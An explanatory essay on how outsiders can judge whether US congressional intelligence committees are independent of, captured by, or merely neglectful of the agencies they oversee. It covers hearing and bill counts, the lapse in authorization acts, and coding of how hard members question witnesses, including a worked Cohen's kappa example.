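# How to tell whether the overseers of secret programs are independent or captured

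## What intelligence overseers do, and what capture would mean

Members of the United States Congress oversee intelligence by reviewing what the country's spy agencies do, what they spend and whether they obey the law. Two committees do most of this work, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Their members see secrets that the public, the press and most other legislators never see, and they work mostly in private.

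Secrecy makes overseers hard to judge. One committee may question an agency for hours in closed session while another approves every request, but outsiders will see much the same thing in both cases: closed doors, a few public hearings and an occasional short statement. Oleszek (2004), in *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, asked whether Congress can act as an effective surrogate for the public under these conditions. He also pointed out that "oversight" can mean either supervision or failure to notice.

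Political scientists have looked for outward signs of whether overseers are independent or captured, such as the number of hearings a committee holds or how long its members serve. The meaning of these signs depends on what overseers are supposed to do and on the various reasons they might do it badly.

### How the committees arose and what they may do

From the founding of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 until the mid-1970s, small subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees oversaw the agency, by most accounts lightly. Oleszek quotes a member of one House panel who recalled in 1963 that it met once a year for two hours and "accomplished virtually nothing". Oleszek adds that later historical work suggests there was more oversight than such remarks imply, so even an insider's testimony is uncertain evidence.

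In late 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on people inside the United States. The Senate and the House each set up an inquiry, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike. Investigators uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal mail opening, and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), many people thought the old oversight subcommittees were too close to the agencies to be objective, and many in Congress blamed the abuses partly on "benign neglect". The founders of the new committees had these two separate complaints in mind.

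The Church inquiry's final report of April 1976 called for consistent and continuing surveillance of the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate's own history, *Church Committee Created*. The Senate established its permanent committee on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22. *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Kaiser, 1978) described the committee's powers over intelligence legislation and budgets as unprecedented. According to The Cipher Brief, the Senate acted by resolution rather than by law so that the committee could claim a right to declassify information without an immediate constitutional fight with the president. The House set up its own permanent committee in July 1977.

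The resolution, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* with amendments up to 2014, gives the committee strong powers. The committee may hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, take testimony under oath and open investigations. It reviews nominees for senior civilian intelligence posts and must report to the full Senate at least every quarter. It may also vote to publish classified information. If the president objects in writing within five days, the committee can take the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session.

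The committee's powers also have limits. The resolution expresses only the "sense of the Senate" that agencies should keep the committee informed. Congress wrote such a duty into law in 1980, but a committee still depends heavily on what the agencies choose to tell it. Under the resolution, the committee is both to provide "vigilant legislative oversight" of the agencies' respect for the law and to make every effort to see that they supply the government with good and timely intelligence. Its members are therefore partly responsible for the success of the agencies they inspect.

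Two groups in Congress control intelligence spending. The authorizers, on the intelligence committees, examine programs and approve activities and spending levels. The appropriators, on the Appropriations Committees, provide the money, and their defense subcommittees do most of that work for intelligence. The Senate resolution forbids appropriating intelligence funds that no bill has authorized, with exceptions for stopgap funding, but an authorizer who wants to punish an agency by cutting its budget still needs the appropriators to agree. If a program survives an intelligence committee's objections, the committee may have objected in earnest and failed to persuade its colleagues.

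### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and deter violations of Congress's goals. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and legislators respond to the complaints. For example, a farmer who loses a subsidy he was due will call his representative without prompting. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mainly on fire alarms.

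In the secret world few alarms ring. Interest groups are scarce and reporters struggle to find out what is going on. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, counted four alarms between 1974 and 2002:

- the newspaper reports of domestic spying
- the Iran-contra affair, in which White House staff used proceeds from secret arms sales to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua
- an intelligence failure in Somalia in 1993, together with the discovery of a Russian mole in the CIA in 1994
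- the attacks of September 11, 2001

Scholars sometimes call a scandal or failure of this size a shock. Johnson estimates that the four shocks led to a total of about three years of intense inquiry over some 28 years. For the rest of that period, oversight consisted of patrols by the members who cared enough to do them.

The intelligence committees are hard for outsiders to judge because nearly all their oversight is done by patrol, out of public view. In farm policy, an outsider can compare the complaints with the response.

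### Four tasks

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), the political scientist Zegart drew on interviews with more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff to identify four tasks of good oversight. Overseers should make sure that intelligence activities are legal, set strategy and funding so that resources match priorities, examine and improve existing programs, and inform the public about the vital role that secret agencies play in national security.

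Among the people she interviewed, legislators and their staff stressed legality, while intelligence officials stressed Congress's part in building public support. Building public support makes capture harder to detect, because an overseer who does it well will sound like an advocate for the agency. A committee can also do well at one task and badly at another, for instance by funding satellites sensibly while missing an illegal wiretap.

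Nearly everyone Zegart spoke to thought oversight was bad and getting worse. This is strong evidence that people who had seen the work from inside were dissatisfied, but it leaves open at least three possible explanations for why the work was poor.

### Capture, neglect and deference

The idea of capture is most familiar from the study of regulation. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a professor at Harvard Business School, quote a newspaper columnist who, after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, described regulators who "come to identify with the regulated industry" and protect its interests against the public's. Carpenter and Moss wanted a stricter definition, because most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show causation. Under their definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, capture has occurred when regulation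 consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry's own intent and action caused this.

Carpenter admitted in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define. He suggested inferring it from the statutes that Congress passed and the president signed. He also placed capture on a spectrum from weak to strong. Moss and Carpenter add that capture has more than one dimension, which fits a committee that might yield easily on budgets but be strict about the law.

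Legislative overseers are captured when they come to serve the interests of the program they watch instead of those of the legislature and the public they act for. Johnson calls this co-optation and compares it to an ambassador who takes on the coloration of the country where he is posted. Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House committee, said that agencies invite overseers to headquarters, give them a nice dinner, and "court them, seduce them". Under Carpenter and Moss's causal condition, weak oversight counts as capture only if something the agency did moved the overseers to its side.

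Zegart herself attributes weak oversight to neglect by members who have little to gain from the work. Voters show little interest in intelligence, and organized groups show hardly more. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Farm interests cluster in particular districts and reward legislators who learn about farming, but intelligence has no comparable geographic base. Members also cannot talk about most of what they do. "No member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on the committee, the former CIA director Michael Hayden told her. On this account, legislators spend their time on other work, and the agencies don't need to win anyone over.

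Oversight can also be weak because of deference, when members hold back because they believe the executive should decide matters of national security. Senator Richard Russell, who headed CIA subcommittees when supervision was light, said in 1956 that if there was one agency whose affairs Congress must take partly "on faith", it was the CIA. In 1973 Senator John Stennis stopped a CIA director who was trying to brief him on operations abroad and told him to go ahead with them without saying more. Johnson concluded in 2003 that co-optation generally seemed a smaller problem than the pervasive sense that Congress should defer, which he found especially among Republicans. This is an experienced observer's overall judgment, and he did not directly test the two explanations against each other.

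Neither Zegart nor Johnson set the three accounts out as rival predictions, but predictions follow from the way each is supposed to work.

| Situation | If capture | If neglect | If deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president wants to cut or restrain the agency | Overseers defend the agency against the president | Little response | Overseers go along with the president |
| Members serve longer and meet officials more often | Sympathy for the agency grows | Little change while the work brings no reward | Little change, since the belief came first |
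| A shock brings cameras and angry voters | Overseers shield the agency or narrow the inquiry | Effort jumps, then fades | Effort depends on the White House's position |
| The same members oversee other security agencies | Favor goes to the agency that courts them | Effort is low wherever voters are indifferent | Restraint extends across foreign and military affairs |
| Overall energy | Can be high, on the agency's behalf | Low | Stops where the executive invokes national security |

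The first situation best distinguishes the three accounts, because it forces overseers to choose between the agency and the president. Such disputes are rare, or at least rarely visible. In an ordinary year, the public record would look much the same under all three accounts, with few hearings and mild questions.

Zegart expected oversight to improve little under President Obama, because the electoral incentives she blamed do not depend on which party holds power. If the main problem were instead deference to the president, and one party were more deferential than the other, oversight should change noticeably when control of Congress changes. Both explanations can be true, since a member who thinks the president knows best has one more reason to neglect oversight.

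### Partners and critics

Adversarial oversight means testing an agency's claims and penalizing it when they fail, whichever party runs the agency. A captured committee would not do this to the agency it serves, though it may still show plenty of anger, and an independent committee can often be friendly. Hamilton thought that overseers at their best are both "partners and critics", a phrase Johnson quoted from a 2002 press report. Such a partner wants the agency to succeed and will argue for its budget when the case is good, but to be independent it must also be willing to say no.

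Porter Goss, a former CIA officer who chaired the House committee from 1997, shows how hard it is to tell whether an overseer is captured. One journalist called him an "unrelenting cheerleader" for the agencies. Johnson thought the label too simple, since the committee's reports under Goss were often hard-hitting. Yet some of Goss's sharpest criticism was of the Clinton administration for neglecting intelligence. He was speaking on the agencies' behalf, so that criticism isn't evidence of independence from them. An overseer can also be tough for personal reasons. Johnson reports that Senator Richard Shelby took up oversight "with a vengeance" after the CIA's director failed to invite him to a ceremony.

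Hamilton's own experience shows a risk of partnership. When rumors of the Iran-contra operation reached Congress, he accepted assurances from White House staff that no such operation existed. An outsider would have had difficulty telling this from capture. Johnson treats it as misplaced trust by a dedicated overseer, and concludes that committees should question suspects under oath and then check the rumors anyway.

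### What makes an indicator valid and reliable

An indicator is something observable, usually a count or a code, that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. It is reliable if different people who apply it to the same facts get the same answer, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to stand for. Suppose two parents time how long their son's bedroom door stays shut to find out whether he is studying. With a decent clock they will agree on the time, so the measure is reliable, but it may not be valid, because he could be asleep.

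Anyone with the same records can repeat counts of hearings and bills, which Zegart also used, but these counts leave out phone calls and emails between staff and agencies, as well as plans that officials drop because they expect the committee to object. Oleszek similarly points out that members often review an agency's conduct in hearings called for some other purpose. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had considered. Measures that rest on judgment, like Johnson's grading of how hard members question witnesses, come closer to the substance of oversight but are somewhat less reliable, since two readers may disagree about what counts as a hard question.

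Indicators of capture have to meet a stricter standard of validity than usual. An indicator can track weak oversight accurately and still be useless for detecting capture if neglect or deference would produce the same reading. It may also measure how active overseers are without showing whether they support or challenge the agencies. Johnson, for example, listed the committee chairs who had shown strong leadership up to 2003, five of nine in the Senate and four of eight in the House, and counted them as strong "whether as advocates or critics". His list includes both Goss and Hamilton.

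## Counting hearings and bills

Political scientists usually measure how much oversight Congress does by counting hearings and bills. Committees leave a record of both, even when they meet in secret. The *Congressional Record*, the official account of Congress's proceedings, has a Daily Digest that lists committee meetings. An outsider can use it to find out how often the House Intelligence Committee held hearings, though not what anyone said in the closed ones.

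Zegart, who built her data with Julie Quinn, used these records to check what her interviewees had told her about the poor state of intelligence oversight. In a 2011 article for the Hoover Institution, she wrote that nobody had compared intelligence with other policy areas in this way.

### Zegart's comparison

Zegart counted the hearings that seven Senate committees and eight House committees held in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. Besides the two intelligence committees, these included committees that covered foreign relations, commerce, taxation, government operations, education, science, transportation and the environment. She also compared the average number of bills that each of four Senate committees considered per year between 1985 and 2005.

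The intelligence committees came last for hearings in every year but one. The Senate committee also came last for bills, by a wide margin.

| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight and Government Reform 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985 to 2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |

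The figure of 23 includes classified hearings, so the gap is not the result of leaving them out. Zegart cites an earlier count by Johnson, who found that the intelligence committees averaged fewer than two public hearings a year from 1975 to 1990.

The gap is too large for small errors in the records to explain. Energy and Commerce, the least busy of the three House committees in the table, held more than three times as many hearings as the House Intelligence Committee. Ranking committees within the same year also keeps changes that affect all of Congress, such as a general decline in hearings, from distorting the comparison.

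None of the four shocks that Johnson listed broke in a year that Zegart sampled, although the inquiries that followed the discovery of a Russian mole in 1994 may have run into 1995. Her figures therefore mostly describe ordinary years, when overseers had to monitor the agencies without a shock to prompt them. This makes her ranking good evidence about routine effort, but not about how the committees responded to a scandal.

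Zegart's count of hearings also leaves out both chambers' Armed Services Committees, which oversee large and partly secret programs. Including them would have been a better test of her explanation that electoral reward drives oversight. Defense contractors lobby openly for fighter planes and tankers, while the makers of spy satellites must lobby behind closed doors, so if she is right, the Armed Services Committees should hold many more hearings than the intelligence committees. If they also held few, secrecy or deference on national security would be a more likely cause.

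### What counts as an oversight hearing

Zegart's essay treats all hearings alike, whether they concern an agency's conduct, a bill, a nomination or a foreign threat. The total for a committee with a large legislative agenda may therefore include many hearings at which nobody examined an agency.

For *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald (2023) read transcripts of oversight hearings by the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1969 to 2018. He found that the committee's oversight fell substantially from the late 1980s. Over time, its members also paid less attention to what officials were doing and more to the merits of the policies under the committee's jurisdiction.

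Energy and Commerce is the committee with 77 hearings in Zegart's table. If MacDonald is right about the trend, some of those hearings had little to do with checking an agency, and the true gap in oversight was narrower than 77 to 23. It is hard to say how much narrower, because the transcripts of the intelligence committees' closed hearings are secret and nobody outside can repeat MacDonald's exercise on them.

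### Bills and jurisdictions

The bill counts are weaker evidence than the hearing counts. A committee can call a hearing whenever it likes, but the number of bills it considers depends largely on its subject matter. The Senate Commerce Committee deals with many industries whose companies and customers want something from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, each intelligence committee has exclusive legislative authority only over the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence community. The Armed Services, Judiciary, Foreign Affairs and Appropriations Committees share authority over the rest of it.

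Bills also differ greatly in scope, but a tally counts a one-page bill the same as a major act. The intelligence committees' main legislation is a single authorization act each year. The act for fiscal year 2010 changed the rules for notifying Congress of intelligence activities, created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, added inspectors general at four Defense Department bodies, and dealt with the powers of Congress's own auditors.

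Shared jurisdiction also affects the hearing counts. When the Judiciary Committee holds a hearing on surveillance, Congress is overseeing an intelligence program, but the hearing doesn't count toward the intelligence committees' total. Zegart's figures therefore measure only the specialist committees' activity, which is part of the oversight that intelligence agencies received.

### Work that leaves no hearing behind

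The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) lists hearings as only one of the intelligence committees' main methods, along with investigations, formal and informal briefings, correspondence, and reports that the law requires from agencies. Most of this work is classified.

The political scientist Joel Aberbach, whose ranking Johnson reports, found that communication between committee staff and agency personnel was the most common form of oversight in Congress as a whole, ahead of hearings. Program evaluations by Congress's support agencies came next. Intelligence overseers have had little use of such evaluations, because for more than forty years the executive branch kept the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, from auditing the CIA and many other intelligence agencies. Of these two methods, they have mainly had staff contact, which outsiders cannot count.

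A count of hearings leaves out briefings, which can be far more numerous. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security sent witnesses to 166 congressional hearings and gave 2,058 briefings, about twelve for every hearing, Zegart reported in her article for the Hoover Institution. At that ratio, the House Intelligence Committee's 23 hearings in 2005 would have been accompanied by about 285 briefings, but the ratio may not carry over, since Homeland Security answered to scores of committees with overlapping jurisdictions. Zegart gave the figures as an example of oversight going wrong, because the department spent 66 work-years in 2009 responding to Congress. Representative Peter King, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, called it "disgraceful".

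Committees sometimes complete an investigation without holding a hearing. Selin describes one in which the staff reviewed a group's posts and emails and drew on reports by the Homeland Security inspector general and information from Congress's support agencies. The committee then published its findings in writing. A study based on hearings would leave out that investigation. Selin adds that most research on oversight looks at only one method, usually hearings, and that few scholars since Aberbach's 1990 book have studied several together.

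Counting briefings as well would not make the total a measure of independence, because an agency can have its own reasons to brief Congress. Anderson (2011) makes this point in a review of Zegart's book *Eyes on Spies*. If a controversial operation goes wrong, an administration will want to show that legislators knew about it in advance. Drawing on some press and insider accounts, Anderson suggests that Leon Panetta, as CIA director, insisted on full briefings partly so that congressional leaders could not later deny knowledge. Overseers who receive such a briefing are better informed, but they also share the blame if the operation fails, which gives them a reason to defend it. An outsider could not tell from a rise in briefings whether the committee had demanded more information or the agency wanted to share the blame.

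### Sixty-two hearings

In the summer of 2004, members of the House Intelligence Committee argued publicly about how much a count of hearings showed about their oversight. The 9/11 Commission's final report, published on July 22 (Oleszek), had found that several committees overseeing intelligence lacked the power and sustained capability to do the job. Porter Goss, the Republican chairman, disagreed. When he opened the committee's first hearing on the commission's recommendations, he told his colleagues that the committee and its subcommittees had already held 62 oversight hearings that year, more than in any other calendar year.

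Jane Harman, the committee's senior Democrat, used the same number to criticize him. "This committee appears to be moving in reverse," she said, according to Holman's PBS report, *Congressional committees role in overseeing intelligence failures*. She asked why, after 62 hearings on relevant topics, members were not marking up two bills that had been waiting in the committee for months. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

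Goss was measuring effort and Harman results, so both could be right. Neither measure shows whether the committee was independent, since a committee can pass a bill because the agencies want it or hold it back because they do not. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican member, offered an innocent explanation for the delay, that Congress could not remake the intelligence community overnight.

Anna Eshoo, another Democrat, made a complaint more relevant to independence. She said members had to ask twenty or thirty questions, worded in a very specific way, before they could get information. A count of hearings doesn't distinguish between those where officials behave like this and those where they answer fully.

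John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, testified that legislators who arrive on Tuesday night and leave on Thursday night can't really do oversight. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican member of the committee, replied that Fridays to Mondays were very effective days for oversight, because members used them to visit intelligence personnel at home and abroad. A count of hearings leaves out these visits. But agencies can also use visits to court their overseers, as Hamilton described, so adding trips to the count would mix inspection with hospitality.

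The drop from Goss's count of 62 hearings in 2004 to Zegart's count of 23 in 2005 is weak evidence that oversight collapsed, because the two may have counted differently. Goss included subcommittee hearings, and Zegart does not specify in her essay whether she did. The year 2004 was also unusual, since the commission's report led to a burst of hearings across Congress. The committee may well have done less in 2005, but we can't tell from these two counts how much less.

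Goss's claim does show what a sample of every fifth year can miss, since by his account the committee's busiest year fell between two of Zegart's sampled years. It also supports her on one point, because if 62 hearings was a record, the committee held fewer in every earlier year, including 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000.

### The annual authorization act

The intelligence authorization act is a very reliable indicator for outsiders, because Congress either passes one or does not. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, called the act the committees' "baseline task". Every Congress passed one for nearly thirty years, until the 109th, which sat in 2005 and 2006, became the first since the 94th to fail. Fiscal year 2006 was the first since 1978 to begin and end without an intelligence authorization.

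The Federation took these facts from the Senate committee's report on its own activities in the 109th Congress. The 36-page report lists the proposals that members debated, the bills they introduced and the hearings they held. Such reports are useful for counting hearings and bills, but overseers write them about themselves and have reason to make the list long. The admission of failure in this one is less against the committee's interest than it looks, because the committee published the report in April 2007, after the Democrats had taken control of the Senate, and its new leaders had less reason to protect the record of the old ones.

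In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists was still writing of a "continuing failure" to pass an authorization bill. Congress passed one in 2010, the first since 2004, according to Zegart. During the lapse, the appropriators kept funding the agencies, but the authorizers lost their main chance to turn their instructions into law.

The lapse was a sign of weakness, but the committees may not have been its only cause. An authorization bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. It can fail because the committee did little, because party leaders gave it no time on the floor, or because the committee demanded more than the president would accept. In the last case, a missing act would be evidence that the overseers pushed hard.

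Events after 2009 show the same difficulty from the other side. The White House threatened to veto the fiscal 2010 act, which tightened several forms of oversight, and later the fiscal 2012 act, over new reporting requirements. President Obama signed both. Zegart notes that Congress removed or weakened several of the 2010 act's key oversight measures before passing it. One would have given the Government Accountability Office stronger power to audit intelligence agencies, but the final version let the Director of National Intelligence decide the auditors' role, which in Zegart's view made audits possible but unlikely. According to the Congressional Research Service, legislators also substantially modified the reporting proposals that had drawn the veto threat against the 2012 act.

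In a yes-or-no record, 2010 and 2012 would count as successes and 2006 as a failure. The veto threats are better evidence of independence, because a captured committee has little reason to propose burdens that the agencies dislike so much that the president threatens a veto. Democrats held the White House and both chambers in 2010, so simple hostility between the parties is unlikely to explain that dispute. The retreats are harder to interpret, because legislators may have given up measures they never much wanted or traded some away to save the rest.

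A count of hearings and bills would also miss one piece of evidence about the 109th Congress. In March 2007 the CIA gave its Agency Seal Medal to Senator Pat Roberts, who had chaired the Senate committee during the lapse. The medal goes to outsiders who have made significant contributions to the agency's work. The agency called his leadership "exemplary", while the Federation of American Scientists observed that, from the CIA's perspective, the committee's low productivity was just about optimal. The award is consistent with capture, but an agency would be just as content with a chairman who was passive out of neglect or deference. It might also thank a demanding chairman who had won it money or legal powers. The medal shows that the CIA was satisfied with Roberts, but not whether the agency had influenced how he ran the committee.

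### Longer series

Zegart's five sampled years cannot show whether a low figure is part of a wider decline. Two other scholars have tracked hearings over much longer periods.

Aberbach, at the University of California, Los Angeles, has data on committee oversight going back to 1961. He counted the days of hearings that were not about legislation and supplemented the counts with interviews and committee reports. Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out* gives some of his results. Excluding the appropriations committees, the number of oversight hearings in the House fell 63 percent, from 782 in the first six months of 1983 to 287 in the first six months of 1997. In the Senate it fell 59 percent, from 429 to 175.

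According to the Wilson Center's *Overseeing Oversight*, Aberbach found that congressional committees were meeting less often overall, but that the share of meetings devoted to oversight had risen to almost a third, higher than in previous decades. "At least in quantitative terms, the watchful eye remains vigilant," he said. That share can rise even when the amount of oversight falls. If a committee cuts its meetings from 1,500 to 600 and its oversight sessions fall from 300 to 200, it holds a third fewer oversight sessions, but their share of all meetings rises from 20 to 33 percent.

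Zegart ranked committees by the number of hearings they held. Ranking them by the share of their meetings spent on oversight could change the verdict on the intelligence committees. These committees handle very few bills, so oversight probably takes up most of their meetings, and they might rank near the top. But for a public that wants someone to watch seventeen agencies, the number of hearings matters more, because it shows how much time members spend on the committee, while the share shows how they use that time.

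Linda Fowler, a political scientist at Dartmouth, compared committees with their own past. According to Lawfare's review of her 2015 book *Watchdogs on the Hill*, she studied formal oversight hearings by the Senate Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees and observed a decline. Her chapter *Guarding the Guardians through Oversight* covers 1947 to 2008. A committee's jurisdiction changes less over time than jurisdictions differ between committees, so these differences distort Fowler's comparison less than Zegart's. Fowler's study also covers the kind of committee that Zegart's hearing count leaves out. Her results suggest that falling attention was not limited to intelligence, and therefore that a fall in hearings at an intelligence committee would be weak evidence that the intelligence agencies had influenced it.

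Hearings also have fewer witnesses than they used to. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that House panels heard 32,898 witnesses in 1977 and 1978, but 6,632 in 2015 and 2016. The average per hearing fell from 17.1 to 4.2. Dividing the totals by these averages gives roughly 1,920 hearings in the earlier Congress and 1,580 in the later one. The number of hearings fell by less than a fifth while the number of witnesses fell by four fifths, so counting only hearings would miss most of the change.

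The committees that deal with national security show a similar pattern. In *Where Have All the Experts Gone?*, Drezner and Fowler (2025) used data on individual hearings by these committees in both chambers, starting in 1995, and found that lack of time and routine duties limit the openings for expert witnesses. With fewer outside experts, fewer people in the room can contradict an agency. In closed intelligence hearings, where few outsiders have the necessary clearance, the agency's account may already be the only one the committee hears.

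### Attention without independence

What a count of hearings can show about capture depends partly on why committees hold them. McGrath (2012) examined hearings in both chambers from 1947 to 2006. He argued that committees hold oversight hearings mainly when an agency's policy preferences differ from their own and when hearings take few resources. His data supported both ideas.

If McGrath is right, a low count may mean that the committee agrees with the agency. Capture would produce such agreement, but members may instead have shared the agency's goals before they joined the committee, or the agency may have dropped plans it expected them to oppose.

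A committee may also hold few hearings because it lacks staff, rather than because it sympathizes with the agencies it oversees. Secret hearings need staff with high clearances, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's full-time staff shrank from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, by Zegart's figures, while the Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 percent. Party control also affects the counts, since committees give less attention to overseeing the executive when the same party holds their chamber and the White House, according to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*.

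A high count of hearings and bills is not a reliable sign of independence. Overseers who want an agency to grow can hold many hearings to show why it needs more money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a now defunct body that oversaw the American nuclear program, was very active and also promoted the program.

Anderson reasonably points out that good and bad overseers alike hold hearings and pass bills, so counts alone can't distinguish them. But good oversight requires a minimum of attention, and comparing a committee with others helps to show whether it is giving that much. Zegart's hearing data are persuasive on this narrower point, since the intelligence committees came last in four of her five sampled years. A committee that seldom meets is unlikely to test an agency's claims well, whatever its members feel about the agency.

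## Who attends, and how hard the questions are

When a committee meets, an outsider can ask who came and what they said. "Most of what we do in oversight is through the asking of questions," a congressional staff member told Zegart. A captured overseer is likely to be reluctant to embarrass the agency, so the questions members ask are a more direct measure of independence than the number of meetings.

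Johnson studied attendance and questioning at Congress's public hearings on intelligence from 1975 to 1990. He published the study in 1994 as *Playing Ball with the CIA* and restated its main findings in his 2003 paper. The set of hearings is small. They averaged fewer than two a year, so there were about 60 at most, even if that average is for each committee separately.

### Attendance and reading

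Johnson concluded that "a good many legislators failed to show up for work." On average, about a third of the members came to routine hearings. By Zegart's figures, the Senate committee had 15 members in 1987 and the House committee had 17, so a witness at a routine hearing would have faced five or six legislators. Members did turn up for hearings about scandals, which the television networks also attended.

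Timothy Sample, a staff director of the House committee, gave Johnson a much higher figure in 2003, saying that 70 percent of members had been attending hearings in recent years. Both figures may be right. Johnson's covers public sessions of both committees, while Sample was describing one committee more than a decade later, and it did most of its work in closed session. Attendance may also have improved, because in 1992 House Democrats gave several seats to younger members with fewer competing assignments. But Sample had a reason to present the committee as diligent, and outsiders could not check his number.

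Attendance is also a poor guide to preparation. Members must read classified documents in a secure location, and their personal staff usually lack the clearances to read the documents for them. In 2009 one intelligence staff member estimated for Zegart that "less than 50 percent of the Members come in and read materials". This is one person's guess, and it doesn't cover how much those who come in actually read. Reading is still worth measuring, because members get no publicity for it, so those who do it probably care about the work. A committee could publish the share of its members who had opened a given report without revealing anything in it.

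Poor attendance and unread files are signs of neglect more than of capture. A committee member who favors the agency has good reason to attend, because the agency needs a defender when a colleague attacks it.

### Softball and hardball

Johnson distinguished "softball" questioning, in which a legislator advocates for the agency or even protects it, from "hardball" questioning, in which the legislator cross-examines officials in detail about how well their programs perform.

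Members differed greatly in how they questioned CIA witnesses. They usually leaned toward advocating for the agency, but most switched to tough questions when the subject was a scandal. The Senate committee was more adversarial than the House committee.

The switch is evidence that the agencies had not captured most members. Captured members would protect an agency during a scandal, when it most needs their support. Members who had merely neglected oversight would behave much as Johnson found, because a scandal draws attention from voters and the press that a routine session does not.

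A scandal also makes hard questions easier to ask. By the time the hearing opens, reporters have usually established some of the facts, and a member can press the witness on them without knowing much about intelligence. In a routine hearing, members have to find the weak points themselves, and few have the background to do it. Zegart found that only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, typically a third or more of the members had military experience, and one staff member told her that with such a background "the questions get sharper". Johnson has since argued that lawmakers "simply lack the time and expertise" to manage intelligence accountability by themselves, according to a Washington Times (2018) review of a later book of his. Some soft questions may therefore come from members who don't know enough to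 ask better ones.

Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, told the House in 1987 that the committees "could have been more rigorous with me", according to Johnson. His remark is valuable because he attended closed sessions as well as public ones. William Colby, an earlier director, testified that several overseers showed little interest in being briefed.

The difference between the two committees is also useful evidence, because both oversaw the same agencies under much the same secrecy. Party politics does not explain it well. Democrats controlled the House throughout the period, while Republicans controlled the Senate for six years under a Republican president, so if party explained the difference, the House would probably have asked the tougher questions. The Senate committee had more powerful members, who may have worried less about annoying an agency. By Zegart's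 count, 73 percent of them held leading positions elsewhere in their chamber in 1987, compared with 47 percent of members on the House committee.

Johnson's results call for some caution because committee members don't choose their styles independently. Johnson observed that when the chair is content to be an advocate, the other members usually are too, so soft questions from fifteen members may reflect the chair's habits.

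Johnson had also worked for the committees. The author's note in his *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (2004) lists him as special assistant to the Senate committee's chair in 1975 and 1976, and as staff director of a House subcommittee on intelligence oversight from 1977 to 1979. That experience would help him recognize an evasive answer, but it also meant he was grading people he had worked for. His 2003 summary mentions no check by a second coder.

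### Two coders and ten questions

Researchers check a code of this kind by having two people apply it separately to the same questions and comparing the results. Suppose a CIA director testifies about a troubled program, and two coders, Ann and Ben, each mark the same ten questions as hard or soft.

| | Question | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would you tell us about the dedication of your officers? | Soft | Soft |
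| 2 | How much more money do you need to finish the job? | Soft | Soft |
| 3 | You told us this would cost $2 billion. Why has it cost $3 billion? | Hard | Hard |
| 4 | Who signed the order to go ahead, and on what date? | Hard | Hard |
| 5 | Isn't your agency a disgrace? | Soft | Hard |
| 6 | Do you have all the legal powers you need? | Soft | Soft |
| 7 | Which of your own analysts disagreed with this estimate? | Hard | Hard |
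| 8 | Are you confident that the program is lawful? | Hard | Soft |
| 9 | What would the country lose if we cut this program? | Soft | Soft |
| 10 | When will the White House stop starving you of funds? | Soft | Hard |

Ann and Ben agree on seven questions out of ten, a raw agreement of 70 percent, but some of that could be luck. Ann marked four questions hard and Ben marked five. If they had handed out their codes at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "hard" 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the time and "soft" 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of the time, so they would have agreed on half the questions by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

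κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.6 or 0.7, so Ann and Ben need clearer instructions.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for routine hearings, where most questions are soft. Suppose Ann and Ben each mark only one question in ten as hard, and they pick different ones. They still agree that the other eight are soft, so their raw agreement is 80 percent, higher than before, even though they agree on no hard questions. But two people who marked 90 percent of questions soft at random would agree 82 percent of the time, so kappa falls to about −0.11.

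Their three disagreements in the table show where the instructions are unclear. Question 5 is an insult that the director can dismiss. Question 10 attacks the White House on the agency's behalf, much like Goss's complaints about the Clinton administration. Ben marked both as hard because he was listening for anger. Question 8 sounds serious, but the director only has to answer yes.

Suppose the coders count a question as hard only if it asks for a specific fact that could embarrass the agency and that someone could later check. All three questions then become soft, and Ann and Ben agree on all ten.

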